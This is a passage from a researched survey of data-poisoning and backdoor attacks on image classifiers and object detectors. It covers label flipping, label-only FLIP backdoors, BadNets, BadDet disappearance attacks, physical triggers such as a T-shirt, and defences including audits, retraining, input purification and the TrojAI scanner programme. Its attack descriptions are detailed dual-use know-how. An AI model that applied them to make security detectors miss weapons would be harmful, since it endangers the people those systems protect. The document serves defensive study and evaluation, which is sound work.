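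*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) attacked several certified defences for image classifiers with actual patterns, and its own defence withstood more than 80 per cent of the attacks for every image collection and pattern size tested. On the most varied collection, three of the defences could certify nearly as many pictures as they protected in practice. If detectors behave the same way, DetectorGuard's low figures may be due more to real weakness than to a conservative proof.

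## Corrupted training labels that weaken one class

Altering the labels on a recognition model's training images changes the model itself, whereas printed patterns, edited files and objects packed in a bag leave it unchanged. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls this label flipping and distinguishes random flips from flips chosen for their effect.

### What a network learns from a wrong label

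Suppose a training set contains 100 nearly identical pictures of a rifle, and 20 of them carry the label "umbrella". The network can't tell the two groups apart, so it has to give all 100 the same probability *p* of being a rifle. Training usually measures error as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label, which makes the average error

−0.8 × ln(p) − 0.2 × ln(1 − p)

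If 20 of 100 rifle images are mislabeled, training loss is smallest when the model gives "rifle" a probability of p = 0.8, the share of correct labels. With 45 wrong labels, p falls to 0.55. A classifier would still output "rifle" in both cases, but a detector with a reporting threshold of 0.6 would miss the gun in the second. Beyond 50 wrong labels, the classifier's output changes too.

Ordinary labelling mistakes do less harm because they are scattered across different classes. If the 45 wrong labels are spread evenly over nine other classes, each of those gets only 5 per cent, and "rifle" is still by far the most common label. Careless annotators also make mistakes in every class, so a general test is more likely to show the damage.

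Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, measured the effect of relabelling randomly chosen training pictures of one class as a single other class. They used CIFAR-10, a public collection of 50,000 small training pictures divided equally among ten classes.

| Share of the class relabelled | Test pictures of that class given the false label | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
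| 10% | 7.7% | 91.7% |
| 20% | 16.2% | 91.0% |
| 30% | 23.0% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 42.9% | 87.6% |
| 100% | 94.9% | 83.0% |

With correct labels, overall accuracy was about 92.4 per cent. The test pictures in the middle column had a faint pattern added, so the results there only approximate those for ordinary pictures.

The calculation with identical rifles predicts no wrong answers until half the labels are false, but here the errors rose almost in proportion to the share relabelled. This is probably because real pictures differ and these networks learned to reproduce nearly every training label, including the false ones. A new picture then tends to get the label of the training pictures it most resembles, so relabelling even a small part of a class does some damage.

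### Trucks that became cars

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) reports a much stronger effect, though in sound recordings rather than images. Dahme trained a small convolutional network on about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne, after relabelling 48 truck recordings, or 0.5 per cent of the collection, as cars. Over three training runs, the network labelled an average of 95.7 per cent of the trucks in the test set as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent.

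The 48 false labels made up only half a per cent of the training set, but they affected 26 per cent of its trucks, because it contained only about 182. In CIFAR-10, however, mislabelling a similar share of a class led to errors on only about a fifth of that class.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. Trucks make up 2.7 per cent of the recordings. If the network had recognised all of them before the relabelling and 96 per cent fewer afterwards, its overall accuracy should have fallen by about 2.6 points, but it did not fall. Relabelling 192 recordings, more than the number of trucks in the training set, gave the same 95.7 per cent loss. Perhaps the network recognised few trucks even with correct labels, although Dahme reports that it mistook almost none of them for cars. Always answering "car" would have scored 84.4 per cent, only about three points less than the trained network. The study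 is therefore weak evidence of how few labels an attacker needs to change.

Labels for an object detector include a box as well as a name, which gives an attacker more to falsify. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026) describes a test on a widely used detector trained on industrial images of steel. False labels on less than 12 per cent of the training data could make the detector seriously misjudge how large and how critical defects were. Altering even more than half of a class's images had little effect. The researchers also tried to make the detector miss defects, the failure closest to a missed gun, but their abstract gives no result for that. On this evidence, the labels need at least as much protection as the images.

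### How an average hides a failing class

A test set might contain 10,000 images, 100 of which show guns. A model labels 9,500 images correctly, including all the guns, for an accuracy of 95.0 per cent. After someone corrupts its training labels, it misses 80 of the 100 guns and does as well as before on everything else. It now labels 9,420 images correctly, for an accuracy of 94.2 per cent. The share of guns it finds has dropped from 100 to 20 per cent, but its overall accuracy has fallen by only 0.8 points, which could easily pass for normal variation between training runs.

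Dahme points out that when a model fails on a class, overall accuracy can't fall by more than that class's share of the test images. In CIFAR-10, where each class is a tenth of the images, relabelling a whole class lowered accuracy by about nine points, which a developer would be unlikely to overlook. Weapons are much rarer than that in most realistic footage. If guns appeared in one percent of the test images, missing every one would lower accuracy by only one point.

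Mean average precision is more sensitive to a drop in one class, because it counts every class equally, however few images the class has. But it still averages the drop across all classes, so with 20 classes, a 20-point drop in one lowers the mean by one point.

Each critical class therefore needs its own test, with enough images and its own rate of missed detections. If a detector really finds 90 per cent of guns, a test with 100 gun images will usually give a result between 84 and 96 per cent, so a modest weakening wouldn't show. With 1,000 images, the range narrows to about 88 to 92. The test labels should also come from someone other than the supplier of the training labels. If the same contractor labels rifles as umbrellas in both sets, the test will count the model's errors as correct.

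### A backdoor made only of labels

A per-class test on images without the trigger can still miss a backdoor. Jha and colleagues showed, using a method they call FLIP, that false labels alone can be enough to plant one. Researchers had generally believed that the training images had to be altered too.

The attacker first trains a network in the conventional way, on pictures of trucks that carry both the trigger and the label "deer", and saves its weights at many points during training. This network is only a guide, and the victim never receives it. The attacker then looks for labels on the *unaltered* pictures that would change the weights in the same way. Starting from saved weights θ, one training step on data that includes the triggered pictures leads to weights θ₁. One step on the unaltered pictures with trial labels leads to θ₂. A program adjusts the trial labels to reduce

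|θ₁ − θ₂|² / |θ₁ − θ|²

The numerator measures how far apart the two steps end. The denominator keeps the large steps early in training from dominating. Trial labels can be fractional, such as 70 per cent truck and 30 per cent deer. At the end, the program picks the pictures whose trial labels lean most strongly towards a wrong class, labels them as that class, and restores the true labels of the rest.

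This can work because training pictures affect the finished network only by changing its weights. Well-chosen false labels on ordinary pictures can change the weights in much the same way that triggered pictures would have.

The team changed 1,000 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10, or 2 per cent. The trigger was a faint wave pattern across the picture. The resulting network classified 99.4 per cent of trucks with the pattern as deer, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 92.4 to 90.7 per cent. Relabelling the same number of randomly chosen pictures from one class succeeded 16.2 per cent of the time.

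FLIP was less reliable under other conditions. With 1,000 false labels, success fell to 48 per cent on a network of a different design and to 21 per cent when the trigger was three altered pixels. An attacker who knew only a fifth of the training pictures reached 22 per cent, even with 1,500 false labels. Xu, Yang and colleagues object in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) that FLIP requires impractical knowledge of the victim's network. Jha and colleagues disagree. Labels they designed for one network worked 98 per cent of the time on a closely related one, but only 40 per cent of the time on a large pretrained network of another type.

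The wave pattern also covers almost the whole picture, so an attacker would need access to the video feed to use it against a camera, as with TNO's overlay in the previous section.

### Triggers made of ordinary objects

In *Clean-Image Backdoor*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) had already planted a backdoor without editing any images, either during training or when triggering it. They attacked models that list everything in an image, using a combination of ordinary objects as the trigger. In one example, the attacker finds the training images that show a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light together, and deletes "traffic light" from their labels. The model learns to leave out the traffic light when all three are present. The attack succeeded up to 98.2 per cent of the time, and on one public dataset it lowered overall mean average precision (mAP) only from 95.2 to 93.7.

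Xu and colleagues later repeated this attack on the same collection and also measured its effect on the targeted class. They compared it with their own method, which finds a variation already present in the images, such as background colour, and relabels the images that show it most strongly.

| Method | Attack success | mAP, all classes | mAP, class under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 87.5% | 91.8 | 74.8 |
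| Xu and colleagues | 67.5% | 93.9 | 93.5 |

A developer who looked only at the third column would see two similar models. A per-class test would probably expose the first attack but not the second, which in other experiments lowered no class's score by more than half a point. A practical drawback of the newer method is that a program has to edit each new image to bring out the chosen feature, and in the tests the program also had to know the image's correct label. However, *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that some unedited images may activate this kind of backdoor.

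### Who can change a label

Crowdsourcing lets strangers label training data. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled the more than 14 million images in ImageNet, a public dataset that researchers use widely. Jha and colleagues argue that honest workers make so many mistakes that a small group working together could go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues consider a dishonest labelling company, which sees many more images and does not need to know anything about the model. An employee or intruder with write access can also change the labels after the workers have finished.

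The labeller can also be another model. Developers often train a small network to copy the outputs of a larger one, a process called distillation. A version of FLIP designed for distillation can pass a backdoor to the copy, although the process had seemed safe because conventional backdoors almost never transferred. In one test by Jha and colleagues, a conventional backdoor's trigger worked on the copy only 0.2 per cent of the time. The FLIP version raised this to as much as 98.7 per cent on a network of the same type.

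Some organisations train a shared model without pooling their images, so each labels its own. *AntiFLipper* (2025) points out that the updates produced by a participant's false labels can be ordinary in size, in which case a check for unusually large updates would miss them. Its defence collects each participant's count of the images in each class that the shared model gets right, then checks for results worse than that participant's mix of classes would explain.

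Many developers also start from material they did not label. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) warn in *AutoDetect* that the wide use of open datasets and pretrained models increases the risk for military systems, and that there is little research on poisoned object detectors. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) describe poisoning data collected from the web as already practical.

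### Records and second opinions

A provenance record shows where each label came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Dahme proposes computing a digital fingerprint of each recording and its label, then combining all the fingerprints into a single signed value. If anyone changes a label, that value changes and the training program stops. This reveals tampering after the labels were recorded, but an annotator who deliberately mislabels a recording from the start still gets a valid fingerprint, so Dahme goes too far in calling such measures the only reliable defence.

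Having several annotators label each image limits the damage that dishonest ones can do. Suppose 5 per cent of annotators mislabel every gun and the others never make a mistake. With one annotator per image, 5 per cent of the guns get a false label. With three annotators chosen independently and a majority vote, about 0.7 per cent do. The protection disappears if all three work for the same dishonest company. Repeating the labelling only for images already labelled "gun" would cost less, but it would miss the mislabelled guns, which carry another label such as "umbrella".

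### What a label audit found and what it missed

An audit uses software to look for labels that don't match their images. Several older audits examine how a network trained on the suspect labels represents each image. Dey and Islam show that this approach works poorly. One of their checks compares each picture's label with those of the 20 pictures most similar to it. When they judged similarity using a network trained on labels corrupted by FLIP, the check separated false labels from true ones hardly better than chance, with an AUC of 54.6 per cent for dogs relabelled as cats, because the network had learned to represent the mislabelled dogs as similar to cats. The AUC rose to 96.7 per cent when they used DINOv2, a public image encoder that wasn't trained on those labels.

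Their best audit compares each picture's DINOv2 representation with the average representation of every class, and removes pictures that fit another class better than the one they are labelled with. They corrupted 1,500 labels, or 3 per cent of CIFAR-10, ran the audit, and trained a new network on the remaining pictures.

| Backdoor | Attack success without audit | Attack success after audit |
|---|---|---|
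| Truck labelled "deer" | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car labelled "truck" | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat labelled "dog" | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog labelled "cat" | 94.7% | 24.3% |

For trucks and deer, the audit removed the backdoor and restored accuracy to 92.2 per cent, close to the 92.6 per cent that a network trained on correct labels achieved. It deleted 2,981 pictures, at least 1,481 of which had correct labels. SPECTRE, an older audit that Jha and colleagues recommend, also stopped this attack but deleted 10,000 pictures. The dog-to-cat backdoor still worked 51 per cent of the time after SPECTRE was applied.

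The audit worked less well when the two classes looked alike. Part of the remaining 24 per cent for dogs is ordinary confusion, since a network trained on correct labels mistook dogs for cats 6 per cent of the time. With a threshold that a developer could set in practice, the neighbour check found 91.3 per cent of the false labels in the truck-to-deer attack but only 67.7 per cent in the dog-to-cat attack, missing about 485 of 1,500. For a weapons detector, this suggests having people check the labels of the classes that most resemble a weapon.

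An audit's detection score is also a poor guide to how safe the retrained model will be. On dogs and cats, a standard method called Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUC than the best audit. But when both deleted the same number of pictures, the attack success rate was 67 per cent after Confident Learning and 26 per cent after the audit. AUC measures the ranking of all 50,000 pictures, but the new model is affected only by which few thousand are deleted.

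An attacker who knows how the audit works can choose false labels that it will miss. At a fixed rate of false alarms, the best audit caught only 1.4 per cent of these labels, while the cruder neighbour check caught 58.5 per cent. But the labels also made the backdoor weaker. In a related test on dogs and cats, it succeeded about 24 per cent of the time after the audit, no more often than the ordinary attack. Dey and Islam caution that their attacker was limited and that a stronger one might do better.

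The audit added only about 8 per cent to the computing needed to train a model once, which is a weak reason not to use one. It is less certain to work on security images. DINOv2 was trained on web photographs that resemble those in CIFAR-10, and Dey and Islam doubt that it would group unfamiliar images, such as medical scans, equally well. Baggage X-rays may pose the same problem.

A developer who has a small set of images with labels known to be correct can also briefly train the finished model on them. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* that this largely removed backdoors planted with altered images, though one of three network designs still responded to a trigger almost 20 per cent of the time.

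## Detectors trained to overlook an object when a trigger is present

The label-only backdoors in the previous section derive from an attack that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg of New York University presented in *BadNets* (2017). They considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a network or downloads a finished one. The customer tests the network on images held back from training and accepts it if it scores well enough. A dishonest supplier can pass this test with a network that errs only when a chosen mark is in the picture. The supplier adds marked, falsely labelled pictures to the training data, and the network learns both the ordinary task and the link between the mark and the false label.

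The team tried this on the detector Faster R-CNN, using photographs of US road signs. The backdoored versions were meant to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the trigger was on it.

| Trigger | Accuracy on all unmarked signs | Accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
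| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that all three backdoored networks would pass a customer's test. The networks' average accuracy supports this conclusion, but their accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 points. A class-by-class comparison with a clean network would have shown the drop, but a customer who has outsourced the training has no clean network to compare with.

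They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. One photograph is weak evidence about other distances and angles, and nobody tested those properly for years.

### Why an ordinary test finds nothing

Let f(x) be an honest network's answer to a picture x. A perfectly made backdoored network g would behave like this:

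g(x) = f(x) if the trigger is absent

g(x) = the attacker's answer if the trigger is present

On a test set without the trigger, g gives the same answers as f, so any score calculated from those answers is also the same, including the rate of missed guns. A larger test set without the trigger can't expose g. Testing each critical class separately can't expose it either, although that can expose a detector weakened by false labels.

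Gu and colleagues compare a backdoored network to a pair of networks, one that classifies signs and one that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's output. The customer usually specifies the network's design, so the attacker can't add a second network, but a single network can learn both tasks. In one of the road-sign networks, the team found three groups of internal units that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. In a simpler network for handwritten digits, the backdoor raised the error on ordinary images by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes lowered it.

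A tester who knew the trigger could add it to the test pictures, but guessing it is hard. Even a square of five by five pixels, each black or white, allows 2²⁵ patterns, about 34 million, and a trigger can also be an everyday object.

### Making a box disappear

The road-sign attack changed a detector's labels but not its bounding boxes. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) extended backdoors to all of a detector's outputs and defined four attacks, two of which matter most for hiding a weapon.

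In a disappearance attack, the trigger makes the detector draw no box around an object of the chosen class. The altered training pictures show such objects with the trigger, but their labels omit the boxes, so the detector learns to treat the combination as background. A weapon detector with this backdoor would miss a pistol shown with the trigger.

In the regional misclassification attack, the detector still draws a box around the object but gives it the wrong label. A rifle carrying the trigger would appear on the operator's screen as an "umbrella", for example, and would not set off a gun alarm, although the box would stay on record.

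The other two attacks are easier to notice. One changes the label of every object in the picture, and the other creates a box where there is no object, which would cause a false alarm in a gun detector.

For the class "person", the table shows the share of people each detector missed and the share of other objects it relabelled "person". It also gives each detector's mAP on ordinary pictures.

| Detector and image collection | Disappearance: success | Ordinary mAP | Misclassification: success | Ordinary mAP |
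|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 67.3% | 76.7 | 88.2% | 67.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, MS COCO | 80.0% | 36.9 | 62.8% | 36.1 |
| YOLOv3, PASCAL VOC | 55.3% | 78.2 | 75.7% | 74.8 |
| YOLOv3, MS COCO | 57.4% | 53.9 | 59.4% | 53.4 |

The two mAP columns are not comparable for PASCAL VOC, because the disappearance test used a larger version of that dataset. Chan and colleagues report that the backdoored detectors' loss of performance on ordinary pictures, compared with detectors without a backdoor, was under 10 per cent in every case.

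The same trigger hid fewer than 5 per cent of people from a detector that had not been trained to respond to it, so covering part of the person does not explain the disappearances. Lowering the reporting threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 would recover hardly any of the missed people, because the detector's average confidence for them was below 0.22, compared with more than 0.75 when the trigger was absent.

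### A T-shirt from an online shop

Chan and colleagues added their triggers to image files with software. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) criticises them for ignoring the physical conditions that change how a trigger looks to a camera. Ma, Li and colleagues had already filmed a trigger in use for *Dangerous Cloak* (2022). They bought a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it for about $3.50 and trained detectors to overlook whoever wore it. They intended the same shirt in another colour to have no effect.

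They filmed 17 clips, each 6 to 22 seconds long, in places including a corridor, a car park entrance and a crowded basketball court, with people up to 10 metres away. The success rates below are averages over 16 of the clips. AP is mAP for a single class.

| Detector | mAP, honest / backdoored | AP for "person", honest / backdoored | Frames in which the wearer was missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 86.2 / 86.1 | 89.2 / 88.7 | 97.9% |
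| YOLOv4 | 85.2 / 86.3 | 89.8 / 89.9 | 98.6% |
| CenterNet | 76.5 / 76.5 | 81.3 / 82.1 | 99.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.8 / 79.8 | 83.5 / 84.6 | 94.0% |

Even a test limited to detecting people would not have revealed a weakness. In two more clips, filmed in a canteen among people who did not know about the experiment, YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet missed the person wearing the trigger in every frame.

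Ma and colleagues report success rates of 17 to 19 per cent for the Leuven card described earlier, though on different footage. With a backdoor, someone who controls the training can make the detector react to an ordinary shirt, which a guard has no reason to question. The designer of a printed card has to find colours that an unaltered detector happens to react to, and the result looks strange.

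The averages somewhat overstate the attack's success. They leave out the seventeenth clip, in which people walked away from the camera, so the bear was out of sight and the detectors found everyone. In two other clips, the detectors also found the wearer during the parts filmed from behind, yet the listed success rates are still between 83 and 100 per cent, apparently because the count omits frames without the bear. The figures therefore apply only when the trigger is visible to the camera, and a second camera behind the wearer would have defeated the attack. The thousands of frames are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they are neighbouring frames from only 17 short clips.

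When Ma and colleagues altered only the training data, Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 14 per cent of frames on average. To reach the 94 per cent in the table, they also had to change the training procedure. Chan and colleagues reached 67 and 80 per cent on Faster R-CNN with altered data alone, although they altered a much larger share of the pictures and tested with pasted triggers. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that altered data alone can't plant this backdoor in a detector that first proposes regions and then labels them.

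### The true label beside the false one

A detector can draw two boxes around one object and give them different labels. Earlier studies counted a misclassification attack as successful if the false label appeared, even if the true one remained. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) repeated the *BadDet* attack on MS COCO, counted both labels, and compared the attack with a stronger one of their own.

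| Detector | Attack | False label appears | True label still appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | *BadDet* | 99.5% | 75.9% |
| FCOS | *BadDet+* | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | *BadDet* | 99.5% | 44.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | *BadDet+* | 99.5% | 3.2% |
| DINO | *BadDet* | 99.3% | 58.3% |
| DINO | *BadDet+* | 97.3% | 1.5% |

(DINO here is a detector, unrelated to the DINOv2 image encoder in the previous section.)

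If a detector draws two boxes around a rifle, one labelled "umbrella" and the other "rifle", the alarm still goes off. The older attack therefore hides a weapon only if the true label disappears, which happened for at most 24 per cent of objects with FCOS, 42 per cent with DINO and 55 per cent with Faster R-CNN. The success rate of 99 per cent was correct by its own definition, but that definition did not require the true label to disappear.

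The original *BadDet* figures probably need less correction in some cases than in others. Chan and colleagues also scored their detectors against the true labels on images containing the trigger. With Faster R-CNN on MS COCO, mAP fell from 36.1 to 5.3, so the detector must have stopped outputting most of the true labels. With YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC, it fell only from 74.8 to 34.4, so the detector probably still output many of them.

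Dunnett and colleagues also found earlier disappearance attacks weaker than reported. On MS COCO they tested four versions meant to hide any kind of object, two from earlier studies and two they had modified. These succeeded 29 to 62 per cent of the time on FCOS and Faster R-CNN, and 32 to 98 per cent of the time on DINO. They object that the original studies inferred disappearance from a fall in mAP, which duplicate or badly placed boxes can also cause. This objection applies less to Chan and colleagues, who counted the individual boxes that vanished. Dunnett and colleagues did not repeat Chan and colleagues' single-class attack, so their results do not contradict its reported success rates of 55 to 80 per cent for triggers pasted into image files.

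*BadDet+* gets its better results by penalising the detector during training whenever it still assigns high confidence to a marked object's true class. With the true class suppressed, the detector either applies the false label or treats the object as background. The attacker must control the training itself, as a supplier does, so a dishonest labeller could not use this method. Dunnett and colleagues found that altering more of the data instead either failed or noticeably damaged ordinary performance.

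Physical triggers also made the new attack less successful. Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on road-sign pictures with pasted triggers, then tested them on photographs of signs with physical ones. With triggers in fixed positions, the attack made signs disappear 93 to 98 per cent of the time when the triggers were pasted and 60 to 85 per cent when they were physical. When the attack was meant to make detectors mislabel signs, they still gave the true label on 19 to 44 per cent of the photographed signs. On YOLOv5, the older attack removed the true label more often than the new one.

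### When the trigger moves or turns

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the trigger is not where it was during training. They trained the DETR detector on pictures with the trigger always in the same place, then moved the trigger step by step across each test picture. The two attacks that make objects disappear succeeded 97 and almost 100 per cent of the time at the original place, but only 16 and 10 per cent of the time when averaged over the whole picture.

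Their own attack varies the trigger's position and size during training. The trigger is a mug, photographed from many angles so that the detector learns the object instead of one view of it. The two disappearance attacks then had average success rates of 91 and 99 per cent over the whole picture. On ordinary pictures, mAP fell from 72.2 to 71.1 with one attack and 71.7 with the other.

This correction matters most when the attacker places the trigger somewhere in the scene, separate from the object to be hidden. A trigger attached to an object moves with it, and when Chan and colleagues put theirs at random places on the object, the attack hid the object 67.8 per cent of the time, about as often as before. In these tests, Liu and colleagues used software to insert photographs of the mug into existing pictures, though they call their attack practical for real cameras. The results show that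 the detector recognised the mug from different sides, but not how much light, blur and partial obstruction would weaken the effect. The filmed T-shirt is still better evidence that a backdoor can work in front of a camera.

### Detectors that take text prompts

Some newer detectors have no fixed list of classes. The operator types the names of the objects to find, and the software compares those words with each part of the picture. In principle, the operator could search for pistols by typing "pistol", without training a gun detector.

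Raj and Arora (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, planted backdoors in two public open-vocabulary detectors, Grounding DINO and GLIP. They assume the attacker is a supplier who adapts the model to a customer's pictures. The supplier leaves the original weights unchanged and trains about 200,000 extra numbers, which the model processes together with the picture and the typed words. The backdoor is in those numbers, so comparing the original weights with the public copy would not reveal it.

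On Grounding DINO, the misclassification attack succeeded 75 to 100 per cent of the time across six small image collections. In every collection, the backdoored model also did better on ordinary pictures than the unadapted one (for vehicles, its mAP was 64.9 instead of 61.5), so a customer would see the improvement that the supplier had promised. In the mushroom collection, every marked object received the false label, but many true labels probably survived there too, because mAP on the marked pictures was still 82.3, compared with 90.2 on ordinary ones.

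Raj and Arora warn against relying on the attack success rate to measure disappearance attacks. It was 100 per cent in almost every test, including one where the average precision (AP) for the target class was 78.57 both with and without the trigger. If a detector rarely assigns high confidence to a class, objects of that class count as "vanished" regardless of the trigger. Raj and Arora therefore also required the trigger to cut the AP by at least half. Their attack met this standard on five of the six collections, including vehicles, where the AP fell from 83.5 to 6.8. The exception was aerial drone pictures, where it fell only from 39.8 to 35.2.

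Rewording the prompt can break the backdoor. In a test where marked vehicles became a "bus", typing "a bus" instead of "bus" lowered the attack's success rate from 79 to 4 per cent and reduced mAP by two points, but typing "buses" lowered the success rate only to 71 per cent. The word that mattered was the false label, which an operator would not know in advance, but an operator could easily check by rewording every class and comparing the results. Raj and Arora expect that an attacker could get around this defence by training on several wordings.

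### Whether this would work on a gun detector

No known published experiment has used a backdoored firearm or baggage X-ray detector. The targets in these studies were mostly people, road signs, vehicles and other everyday objects. The closest example to a single-purpose safety system is a mushroom detector, which *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (2026) uses to illustrate the danger of outsourcing training. The idea that a detector could learn to overlook marked guns is an inference from results on other objects.

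It is reasonable to infer that the attack would also work on firearms, because nothing in the mechanism depends on what the object is. The success rate is harder to predict. When Chan and colleagues tried to make sheep disappear, the attack succeeded only 37 per cent of the time, which they attribute to how few sheep there were in their pictures compared with people. A specialised gun detector, trained on many pictures of guns, might not have this problem. Size could be a greater obstacle. The misclassification attack did worse on MS COCO, which Chan and colleagues attribute to its many small objects, and a handgun usually fills little of a security camera's frame. The T-shirt hid the person wearing it, but the filmed tests did not cover whether a trigger could hide something a person carries.

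### Retraining the model or cleaning the picture

Brief retraining on trusted pictures largely removed backdoors from the classifiers that Truong and colleagues tested, but retraining has been less effective on detectors. After Chan and colleagues retrained their detectors on a clean collection, misclassification attacks succeeded only about 18 per cent of the time, but disappearance attacks still succeeded 63 per cent of the time on Faster R-CNN and 51 per cent on YOLOv3. Ma and colleagues retrained a backdoored CenterNet to recognise two more kinds of object, and it still missed the person wearing the trigger T-shirt in 79 per cent of frames, down from 99. Dunnett and colleagues retrained on only 50 or 100 clean pictures, and their disappearance attack still worked more than 40 per cent of the time in most cases. Retraining is worth doing, but a customer can't assume that it has removed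 the backdoor.

Another approach is to disrupt the trigger before the picture reaches the detector. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) makes many copies of each picture and damages them in different ways, such as with blur, noise or artificial snow. A diffusion model repairs the copies, the detector runs on each one, and the program keeps the objects detected in enough of them. Real objects tend to remain detectable after every kind of damage, while a trigger may work in some copies and fail in others. In a misclassification test on MS COCO, this raised mAP on pictures containing the trigger from 0.4 to 52.0 and cut the attack success rate to 1.5 per cent. The method needs no access to the model's internals or training data.

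The method needs more than one damaged and repaired copy. In a disappearance test with blur alone, 30 per cent of the attacks still succeeded and mAP fell from 78.3 to 51.5. Processing many copies would take a lot of computation for live video. Zeng and colleagues also assume that a trigger is a fragile pattern that looks unlike anything natural. This assumption fits a small chessboard better than a T-shirt or a mug, which a repair model might restore as faithfully as the rest of the scene.

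Chan and colleagues proposed a check that requires less computation and flags suspicious pictures without repairing them. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of ordinary pictures, a camera checked once a second would produce about 4,300 false alerts a day. Scanning the model once, before installation, avoids these daily alerts. But *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that ODSCAN, a scanner built for object detectors, fails when an attack does not make the detector mislabel one particular class as another.

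## The TrojAI programme's search for hidden triggers

In February 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme to find out whether a backdoor can be detected in a finished model. Work began in 2020, and a second phase from 2022 also covered removing backdoors. The programme assumed a customer who gets a model from an outside supplier, often can't see the training data and doesn't know the trigger. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that reducing the threat is feasible but not simple, and that complete removal is still unsolved.

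### A blind test on thousands of models

Outside testers, led by NIST, built 19,264 models, including 6,790 image classifiers and 918 object detectors. About half of the 19,264 had a backdoor. In most rounds the testers split the models into three groups. They published the first group with the answers, so that the competing research teams could develop scanners, which are programs that recognise backdoored models. They kept the second group secret and used it for scoring. They used a third group, also secret, to check whether a team had merely tuned its scanner to the second group by submitting it repeatedly, which it could do about every 12 hours.

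The teams submitted their scanners to NIST, which ran them on the secret models using machines isolated from the internet, so no researcher could examine a suspicious model by hand. For each model, the scanner returned a probability that the model had a backdoor. The main score eventually became AUC, which here measures how well a scanner ranks backdoored models above clean ones. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent.

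In the early image rounds, the testers pasted objects such as traffic signs onto street scenes and used coloured polygons as triggers. Some triggers worked on every class, others only on one class, at one place on the object or in one colour. A few triggers were colour filters over the whole picture. In the object-detection rounds, a trigger could delete, add, move or relabel a bounding box, much as in *BadDet*. For example, one detector found every zebra in a photograph except the one with the trigger patch on it.

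Because half of the models had a backdoor, the tests were easier for scanners than real use would be. Suppose a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. In a TrojAI round, nine out of ten flagged models would have a backdoor. If only 10 of 1,000 models on a download site had one, the scanner would flag 9 of those and 99 clean ones.

### Weight analysis

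The first of the two main methods never shows the model a picture. It looks for traces that the backdoor left in the weights.

A hidden trigger may leave traces in the weights of a classifier's last layer. For each class, this layer multiplies several hundred internal values by a row of weights and adds up the products. In most designs, none of the values is negative. A trigger that makes the classifier label every picture "umbrella" has to raise the "umbrella" score whatever else the picture contains, so the "umbrella" row tends to collect unusually large positive weights. A team from the University of California San Diego added up the weights in each row and used a standard statistical test to check whether one total stood out. The argument is weaker for a trigger that affects a single class than for one that works on all classes.

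Most teams instead used machine learning to find the traces. They took models known to be clean or backdoored and calculated summary figures for every layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight and the spread of the weights. They then trained an ordinary classifier on these figures to tell the two groups apart and applied it to new models. A simpler version, linear weight analysis, uses the weights themselves. It can subtract the weights of a reference model, select the 1,000 that best separate the two groups, and combine them in a linear score.

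The table compares one version of linear weight analysis with the best competing result in three rounds. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the scanner gave to the right answer, so lower is better.

| Round | AUC, linear weight analysis | AUC, best competitor | Cross-entropy, linear weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, September 2022 | 99% | 96% | 0.10 |
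| Object detection, August 2022 | 96% | 96% | 0.26 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 52% | 93% | 1.14 |

A scanner that gave every model a 50 per cent chance of having a backdoor would have a cross-entropy of 0.69. In the last round the method scored worse than that, because it was often confident and wrong. The competitor's 93 per cent shows that the backdoors in that round could be found. Two other approaches, one based on weight statistics and one on how models mislabelled pictures with trial triggers, reached 75 and 76 per cent.

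One team suspected that the triggers in the February 2023 round were so varied that they left no consistent trace. The teams also had fewer example models of each design to learn from, about 40 (121 across three designs) compared with 72 in August 2022.

A more general problem is that backdoors can be harder to find in large networks. A large network doing an easy task has more weights than it needs, and a backdoor can be spread across them in changes too small to notice. In one set of tests, detection accuracy fell as models grew, though the larger models also differed in design.

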